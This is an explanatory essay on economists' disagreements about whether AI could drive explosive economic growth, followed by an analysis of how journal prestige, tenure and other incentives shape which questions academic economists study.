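A country today can't grow very fast just by building more machines, because it soon runs out of people to operate them. AI could remove this limit. If computers and robots can do all the work, the economy can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. In the simplest model of such an economy,

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of equipment − wear and tear.

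Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its equipment each year. If each dollar of equipment produces 40 cents a year, which is roughly today's figure for all capital, growth is 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3 percent. Now suppose $50,000 buys a robot that produces $100,000 a year. Each dollar of equipment then produces $2, and growth is 0.20 × 2 − 0.05 = 35 percent. This calculation doesn't assume that AI speeds up research. Moll and Imas doubt that such growth will happen soon, but they agree that a standard undergraduate model can produce it from ordinary-looking numbers.

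Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research group Epoch AI, made a careful version of this argument. They added that the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that automating many tasks quickly would itself cause a large jump in output. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of such growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent, assuming AI can broadly replace human labour.

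In a later model by Epoch AI, economic growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. That looks incompatible with Jones and Tonetti's example, in which infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by less than a fifth in total.

Part of the difference is that their example keeps everything else fixed, including the jobs of the people AI has replaced. If those people, who earn half of all wages, moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, the same equations would give a gain of about 48 percent. That is 2 percent a year if spread over twenty years, or 22 percent a year over two. The two sides could therefore agree fairly closely on how much AI will eventually raise output and still disagree widely about growth rates, because they expect the gain to happen at different speeds.

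History offers some support for forecasts of fast growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth is much faster today than before the industrial revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers. But two accelerations are very few to generalize from, and both took far longer than a decade. He also notes that many countries have grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Those countries could copy existing technology, but their growth shows that an economy can build factories and roads at that pace.

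### Four to five percent

Moll and Imas take a position between the survey and the technologists. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent.

They recommend asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. This is a useful check because most people would probably find it hard to believe that they will be ten times as rich by 2041. But it only tests a forecast against people's intuitions, which come from a world in which growth has been about 2 percent a year.

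They mainly argue that growth above 10 percent requires five things at once. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on the things it automates, instead of shifting their money to care or scarce land. Firms must invest and find buyers for their output. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. AI must also speed up research enough to make technology improve explosively.

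If the five items were independent and each had a 60 percent chance, the chance of all five would be 0.6⁵ ≈ 8 percent. But they are not independent, since AI that does research well will probably also automate other work sooner. The fifth may not be necessary either, as the example with the $50,000 robot shows. The list therefore describes well what could go wrong, but it is weaker evidence for "extremely unlikely". The second item seems the most convincing because it repeats the weak-links argument, which the falling income share of computers supports.

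Moll and Imas also mention a bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. That would be true whether growth was 2 percent or 10 percent, so the bet doesn't test their baseline.

Their baseline is nearly twice the median economist's forecast and higher than even the economists' median for the rapid scenario. Economists who have thought hard about AI can evidently differ widely from the survey's median forecast without expecting explosive growth.

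### Why long debates changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster first said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win prizes for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the experts' median was still 25 percent and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent.

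Participants had dozens of questions to answer, so they may not have had time to absorb the other side's arguments. The institute therefore ran a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months they spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise their opponents' arguments well enough to satisfy them. Their forecasts did not converge either.

The Asterisk essay, whose author is sceptical of explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak and that people mostly rely on what they thought likely before hearing them. Bayes' rule, which says how much evidence should change a probability, shows why they would still disagree. If one person starts at 5 percent and another at 25 percent, weak evidence will leave them with different probabilities even if they agree on how strong it is.

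| How much likelier the evidence is if explosive growth is coming | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| (before any evidence) | 5% | 25% |
| 2 times | 10% | 40% |
| 50 times | 72% | 94% |

Reasonable people whose forecasts start far apart will stay far apart until the evidence is very strong, even if they agree about that evidence. An argument about robots or bottlenecks rarely makes one outcome 50 times more likely than the other. This explanation fits the results better than stubbornness alone, but it doesn't explain why the superforecasters moved further from the experts.

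It is less clear which beliefs people disagree about. The economist Tom Cunningham collected forecasts of AI and growth and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks people disagree mainly because economists believe weak links seriously limit growth.

Karger and colleagues split the variation in their economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 by source. About 79 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario contributed 16 percent, and disagreement about which scenario would occur contributed 0.3 percent.

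The last figure partly follows from the economists' modest forecasts. If an economist believes that rapid progress would add one point to growth, raising its probability from 7 to 20 percent changes her forecast by 0.13 points. If she believed it would add 20 points, the same increase in probability would change her forecast by 2.6 points. The result is therefore good evidence about why economists disagree with each other, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with people who expect growth of 30 percent, few of whom took part in the survey. Participants may also have imagined different machines when they read the same scenario description.

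### Productivity and jobs so far

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The official estimate five weeks earlier had been 3.6 percent. The new figure is very high, but quarterly productivity growth is erratic. In the first quarter the rate was only 0.3 percent, revised down from 0.8 percent, according to Quartz (2026).

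Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter, up from the 2.1 percent first estimated in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist expected output per hour to grow 2.0 percent a year in 2025–29, or 3.2 percent a year in the rapid scenario. The latest year's growth was between these two forecasts, somewhat closer to the 2.0 percent one.

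Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, although GDP grew at a rate of 4.3 percent, and employment fell in November. If AI were replacing workers, we would expect strong output with little hiring. But output per hour also commonly jumps when output does, because firms get more work from their existing staff before they hire. Economists cited by Reuters treated November's fall in employment as temporary.

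Studies of particular workers are more informative than national totals, but they conflict. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but they could see which firms used AI, and the decline was not linked to its use. Something else may have reduced hiring in those jobs, at least in Denmark. However, a firm might also stop hiring junior workers because it expects to use AI later, and comparing firms that already use AI with those that don't would miss this effect.

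National data will take years to separate the milder forecasts. Suppose that random ups and downs move annual productivity growth by about 1.5 points in a typical year. The average over *n* years then has a typical error of 1.5/√*n* points. For the gap between 2.0 and 3.2 percent to be twice that error takes

(2 × 1.5 / 1.2)² ≈ 6 years.

Growth of 15 or 30 percent would be obvious within a year or two.

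## What economists choose to study and what the profession rewards

How soon economists can answer large questions, such as those about AI, depends partly on how many of them try. Academic economists mostly choose their own topics, and critics say the profession rewards the wrong choices. To support this, critics have to show that economists neglected something important and that the rewards caused the neglect. Some good evidence supports the first claim, but much less supports the second.

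### What economists said in 2010 they should study

In August 2010 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, asked social scientists to name the big questions of the next ten or twenty years in replies of up to about 2,000 words. *Rebuilding the Mosaic* (Gutmann and Friedlander, 2011) explains that the replies were the core of a year-long review of the NSF's priorities. Economists published 55 papers together as *Ten Years and Beyond*. Those listed on a Lawrence University blog include papers by David Autor and Lawrence Katz on jobs and technological change, Randall Kroszner on the financial crisis, and Kenneth Rogoff on the challenges facing macroeconomics.

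The blog post *Ten Years and Beyond, Ten Years Ago* (2020) summarises the views of several economists. Matthew Jackson wanted to know how people's social networks affect wages and employment. Herbert Gintis and Scott Page wanted economists to study the economy as a complex system, and Gintis recommended agent-based models. Andrew Lo asked for a complete theory of human behaviour. Ricardo Reis expected the next revolution in economics to come from working with other fields, including neuroscience. Dani Rodrik thought economists had become overconfident in a few favourite models and had forgotten others that led to very different conclusions.

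Many of these authors named their own speciality, so the collection is a poor guide to what the field considered important. But they chose their questions in advance, which lets readers check how those questions have fared.

Economists have done well at market design. In his NSF "Grand Challenge" white paper on market design (2010), Alvin Roth wanted economists to understand markets well enough to fix broken ones and build new ones. In 2016 and 2017, the US government used an auction designed by economists to buy airwaves from television stations and resell them to mobile phone companies for almost $20 billion. Market design suits economists unusually well because they write the rules and soon find out whether the market works. The NSF deserves little credit for this success, since economists had been designing markets for fifteen years before its call.

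Research on networks has also advanced, largely because internet companies have the data. In 2022 Jackson, Raj Chetty and many colleagues published a study of 21 billion friendships on Facebook. Children from poor families grew up to earn more in places where poor people had more rich friends. The friendships may not be the cause, because those places may also have better schools or more jobs.

Complexity has made less progress. In *Economics Research in the Twenty-First Century*, Gomes sorted the 11,356 articles that seven leading journals published between 2000 and 2024 by topic and method. He thinks the idea of the economy as a complex, evolving system is promising, but finds that it has not yet entered the field. The agent-based model of Austria that forecast about as well as standard models appeared thirteen years after the NSF's call. Reis has so far been wrong about neuroscience, since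 brain scans have changed macroeconomics very little, but he was right that surveys and data on what people do online would become important.

### Five journals and a career

Young academics need tenure, a permanent post, and in economics five journals have a large influence on who gets it: the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies*, *Econometrica* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. In *Publishing and promotion in economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2018) followed the careers of economists hired by the top 35 American departments between 1996 and 2010. Those with three articles in these journals received tenure at a rate 370 percent higher than those with a similar number of articles elsewhere. If the second group had a 5 percent chance of tenure in a given year, the first would have a chance of about 24 percent.

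The comparison doesn't prove that the journals' names make the difference, because the first group may have written better articles. Heckman and Moktan therefore asked junior economists about two hypothetical candidates, identical even in the number and quality of their articles, except that only one had published in the top five. If departments cared only about quality, each candidate would have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. Respondents in the top ten departments put the chance for the top-five candidate at 89 percent on average. These are beliefs about tenure committees and could be exaggerated, but young economists act on them when they choose projects.

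Publication in the top five journals is also an unreliable guide to an article's influence. Three other journals published 13.6 percent of the most-cited 1 percent of articles. The median article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, which is outside the top five, had more citations than the median article in the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Review of Economic Studies* combined.

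In the version published in 2020, Heckman and Moktan conclude that relying on the five journals "incentivizes careerism over creativity". They argue that follow-up work is easier for referees to judge, so ambitious young economists do more of it. They also found that editors tend to select papers by people they know, although the research on this slightly favours the view that inside knowledge helps editors find good papers. Their data show how much the journals matter for careers, but not which topics economists gave up as a result.

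Tenure offers a partial test of whether the fear of losing their jobs keeps economists from trying bold ideas. If it does, they should try more of them once their jobs are safe. Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Edward Van Wesep checked this in 2018 for everyone who had passed through the top 50 economics and finance departments since 1996. The number of articles and the share that became highly cited peaked around tenure and then fell for a decade, while the number of poorly cited articles rose. This is evidence against the simplest version of the incentives argument. But economists have spent ten years or more learning to work in a particular way by the time they get tenure, and they may find it hard to change.

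### Precise answers and important questions

The Nobel laureate George Akerlof argues in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (Akerlof 2020) that economics as a whole, not just a few journals, rewards "hard" (precise and technical) research over "soft" research. He thinks topics that are difficult to study precisely therefore get too little attention, however important they are. In his view, economists favour hard research partly because they are proud of being more rigorous than other social scientists, partly because it helps them show how clever they are when they come up for promotion, and partly because the field attracts people who like it.

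Akerlof gives the 2008 crisis as one example in a talk called *Sins of Omission* (Akerlof 2017). He described how macroeconomists had a standard model at the centre of their field and many papers that each changed one assumption, keeping everything else simple so that readers could see the effect. The crisis, however, came from several features working together, such as short-term borrowing, falling house prices and managers who hid their risks. A paper that combined them would have been messier and harder to publish. Statistical work would not have made up for this omission, because few large firms had ever been in such danger, and those that were had reason to hide it.

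This matches the documents from before 2008, which show that different people understood different parts of the danger. But Akerlof supports his theory with examples that also fit other explanations. Economists may have kept the pieces separate because the computers of the time could not handle the combined models, or because the calm postwar decades had made financial trouble look unimportant. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to find good papers that combined the pieces and see whether journals rejected them.

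### How many articles on climate change

Climate change is the best-documented case of neglect. In *Why are economists letting down the world on climate change?* (2019), Oswald and Stern searched nine general economics journals for the words "climate", "carbon" and "warming", then removed articles on unrelated subjects, such as the climate of industrial relations. Of about 77,000 articles, 57 were about climate change. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the most-cited journal in the field, had never published one.

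The figure of 77,000 makes the neglect look worse than it was, because it must include many articles from before global warming was a widespread concern. At the publication rate in Gomes's data, nine journals would have published only about 12,000 articles between 2000 and 2019. Even if all 57 climate articles appeared in those years, they would be only about half a percent of the total.

Newer counts are higher. Gomes classifies 271 of his 11,356 articles, or 2.4 percent, as being about the environment. This includes environmental problems other than climate change, so it isn't directly comparable with the older counts. He gave each article three labels from a list of 100, so the average label has about 341 articles. The environment is therefore somewhat neglected in these journals, but no longer absent. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published its first climate article in 2021, and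 in 2026 it published Bilal and Känzig's estimate of the damage from warming.

General journals also give an incomplete picture of economists' work on climate change. *Economists and the climate* (Sterner, Ewald and Sterner) describes environmental economists as very engaged with the subject and mainstream interest as moderate. The field had specialists as early as the 1970s, when Nordhaus was modelling the economics of carbon dioxide, but other economists rarely joined them.

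Oswald and Stern think economists are stuck in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Suppose that a journal accepts 10 percent of papers on familiar topics but only 6 percent of climate papers, because few referees know the subject. An economist who values a published climate paper one and a half times as much as any other compares

1.5 × 6 = 9 with 10,

and chooses the familiar topic. If many of her colleagues wrote about climate, referees would learn the subject and might accept 10 percent of those papers too. She would then compare 15 with 10 and switch. So the same people with the same values could end up with either many climate papers or hardly any.

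Oswald later helped test the idea. Pestel and Oswald (2021), in *Why Do Relatively Few Economists Work on Climate Change?*, surveyed 281 members of a large network of mostly labour economists. About 91 percent were concerned or very concerned about climate change, but 72 percent had never done research on it. The table lists the reasons given by those who hadn't.

| Reason for not having worked on climate change | Share who said it applied |
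|---|---|
| Not enough time or resources | about 80% |
| Other reasons | 54% |
| No interest in the topic | 23% |
| Poor chances of publication | 12% |
| Discouragement by employer | 7% |
| Research would have no impact on society or policy | under 4% |

Twelve percent mentioned publication, fewer than one would expect if the equilibrium story were right. Among the economists who had worked on climate change, over 60 percent gave good chances of publication as one of their reasons. Pestel and Oswald call the story "an unproven conjecture". The survey doesn't refute it either, because someone who has no time for a topic has usually put something else first, and may have done so for career reasons. Some respondents also mentioned the effort of learning a new field, which would hold economists back even if journals readily published climate papers. Only 16 percent of the people invited took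 part in the survey.

In a newspaper article with the historian Naomi Oreskes, Stern also blamed weak climate policy partly on economic analysis. The environmental economist Robert Stavins replied that this was "giving entirely too much credit to the influence of economists". He has a point, since economists have recommended a carbon price for decades and most governments have set one far too low or not at all.

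### What economists think of their own field

The largest survey of how economists view research found that most want it to change. Andre and Falk (2025), in *What's Worth Knowing?*, invited nearly 54,000 economists who had recently published in English, and used the answers of 7,794. Half of the survey, which ran in 2020, asked about trade-offs between research goals. Respondents could say that the current balance was about right or that it should move one way or the other.

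| Economics should have more... | Agree | About right | Prefer the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| insights from other fields | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| risky research | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| new approaches, less incremental work | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| important questions, less rigorous proof of cause and effect | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| policy relevance, less research from pure interest | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| theory that explains, less theory that predicts | 47% | 31% | 22% |

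The fourth row supports Akerlof, because a majority of respondents would accept less certain answers if the questions were more important. The last row shows that more than twice as many wanted theory to concentrate on explaining the economy as on predicting it, which matters for anyone who judges economists by their forecasts.

The other half of the survey asked how economists should divide their articles among topics. Respondents wanted more articles on public economics and economic history, and fewer on microeconomics, finance and industrial organisation (the study of competition between firms), the three most common topics. Reviewers and editors at the top journals largely shared the majority's views, so they don't seem to believe the current balance is right.

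In a second survey, of about 1,100 economists, many agreed that publishing well and finding a good job were central to their choice of projects. Most also greatly underestimated how many colleagues wanted research that was more relevant, disruptive and open to other fields. They thought papers in the existing style were easier to publish. Andre and Falk suggest that economists may therefore keep writing such papers to please colleagues who would prefer a different kind of research.

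This is better evidence for the influence of incentives than the counts of climate articles, because economists themselves say that they choose strategically. It is still limited, because respondents give up nothing by stating a wish in a survey. An economist can want the field to take more risks while hoping that somebody else takes them, and hardly anyone will argue for quantity over quality. A stronger test would be to tell a random half of young economists what their colleagues actually think, and see whether they start different projects than the other half.

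### Reading and citing other fields

Nearly four in five economists in the survey wanted to learn more from other fields, but economists have a reputation for ignoring them. In *The Superiority of Economists* (2015), Marion Fourcade, Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan counted citations from 2000 to 2009 in the main journals of economics, political science and sociology. In the *American Economic Review*, 0.8 percent of citations were to the top 25 political science journals, while in the *American Political Science Review*, 4.1 percent were to the top 25 economics journals. The imbalance with sociology was even larger. The paper also cites a 2006 survey in which 57 percent of American economics professors disagreed that knowledge from several disciplines is generally better than knowledge from one.

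A 2020 study by Joshua Angrist and four colleagues was more favourable. It found that other fields were citing economics more often, mainly because of its empirical work, and that economists had become more likely to cite other social sciences. Fourcade and her colleagues' data end in 2009, so the two studies are compatible. Economists may have been citing other social sciences more often, but from a low starting point.

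Neither count shows that economists missed anything by reading so little political science. They may have cited it rarely out of arrogance, or because it had little to offer on the questions they were asking. The neglect of history is a clearer example of a loss, because the most useful evidence on financial crises came from old records of lending and bank failures, which few macroeconomists were using before 2008.

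### Undisclosed ties to banks

Some critics worry more about money from outside the university than about journals. In 2012 Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth and Gerald Epstein published a study of 19 well-known academic economists from two groups that had proposed reforms of financial regulation. Most also had positions with private financial firms, for example as directors or advisers, but rarely mentioned them when writing about regulation in academic papers or newspapers.

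An economist who earns money from banks may be less critical of them, perhaps without realising it. But the study measured disclosure and could not show whether the ties had changed anyone's advice. Its sample is tiny, and firms may well hire economists who already agree with them. Many economists without such ties were also complacent before 2008.

The 2010 documentary *Inside Job* made these ties widely known. It drew attention to the $124,000 that the Icelandic Chamber of Commerce had paid Frederic Mishkin for a 2006 report, which found Iceland's financial system broadly sound. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in 2008. In January 2011, about 300 economists signed a letter calling for a code of ethics, and a year later the American Economic Association adopted new disclosure rules. Authors in its journals must name any interested party that has paid them $10,000 or more over the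 past three years. They must also disclose relevant unpaid positions, such as a seat on a board.

The association's disclosure rules are binding only in its own journals. The association only urges members to follow them in newspaper articles and when they testify to legislators, where a bank's adviser could have the most direct influence on policy. Disclosure also doesn't stop the payments, so readers learn about a possible bias but still have to guess how large it is.

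### Narrow training

In their August 2009 letter to the Queen, Hodgson and nine other economists blamed the way economists were trained. They argued that leading departments taught mathematical technique and left out psychology, philosophy and economic history, so economists lacked the judgement to see the financial system as a whole and took too little notice of warnings that weren't expressed in numbers. The letter quotes an American Economic Association commission that had made a similar complaint in 1991, fearing that universities were producing "too many idiot savants skilled in technique but innocent of real economic issues".

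If mathematical training had been a major cause of the failure, economists with a different education should have done better. Some did, such as Wynne Godley, who had no doctorate in economics. But Rajan and Shiller both had doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Roubini had one from Harvard, so a conventional education didn't stop them from seeing danger. Four examples are too few to settle the question, and the letter includes no systematic comparison.

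The field was also moving away from pure theory when Hodgson and his colleagues wrote. Daniel Hamermesh classified articles in three leading journals and found that the purely theoretical share fell from 58 percent in 1983 to 19 percent in 2011. Over the same period, the share based on data the authors collected themselves rose from 2 to 34 percent.

Angus Deaton criticised this newer style too. In *Rethinking My Economics*, a 2024 essay for an IMF magazine, he wrote that the methods economists now favour draw attention to local effects and away from important but slow-acting causes. He thinks historians are often better at identifying such causes. He also accused economists, including himself, of thinking too little about power and ethics. He had changed his mind about several policies and now doubted that free trade had helped American workers.

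Noahpinion's *Twilight of the economists?* dismisses much of the essay as "a pastiche of populist political causes" and blames macroeconomic theory instead. But it agrees that economists gave little attention to the rise in inequality after the 1970s and that their support for free trade left them unprepared for competition from China.

The example of trade is partly evidence against Deaton's complaint about methods. Economists changed their minds largely because Autor and his colleagues compared American regions, the sort of local comparison Deaton considers limiting. The comparison showed damage that many economists, following the usual theory of trade, had expected to be small and brief. But the study came out in 2013, more than a decade after China joined the World Trade Organization, too late to influence the policy. Such delay is a drawback of methods that need years of data.

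More attention doesn't guarantee useful answers, either. Gomes counted 491 articles on politics, far more than on an average topic, yet Brookings lists the retreat of democracy among the problems that economists have done little to help with.

### The case for small questions

A good defence of studying narrow questions is that economists can answer them. Raj Chetty told Big Think that one of the biggest challenges is to isolate the effect of each policy, so that governments can learn which ones work. Economists can then combine many such results to answer a broader question. In 2020 Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser combined estimates for 133 American policies from the previous half-century. Spending on the health and education of poor children had the highest returns, and many of those programmes paid for themselves, because the children later earned more and paid more tax. No single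 study could have shown that, though any exaggeration in the original estimates carries over into the combined result.

The value of working on a question depends on how much the answer is worth and how much one more researcher improves the chance of finding it. Suppose the answer to a large question is worth 1,000, and one more economist raises the chance of finding it by 0.1 percentage points. Her expected contribution is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If she instead works on a small question worth 10 and raises the chance of an answer by 50 percentage points, her expected contribution is 5. She should choose the small question even if she doesn't care about her career.

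But each additional economist who studies the same small question adds less. Once fifty people have worked on it, another might raise the chance of a better answer by only 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.2, and she would do more good working on the large question. Counts of articles can't show when a topic has reached this point, because they measure how many economists work on it, not how much another would add.

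Before 2008, the history of financial crises was probably a large question on which one more economist would have added a lot. Anyone willing to collect the old records could have contributed. A fairly small number of researchers collected them, and within about fifteen years they had estimated how much a credit boom raises the risk of a crisis.
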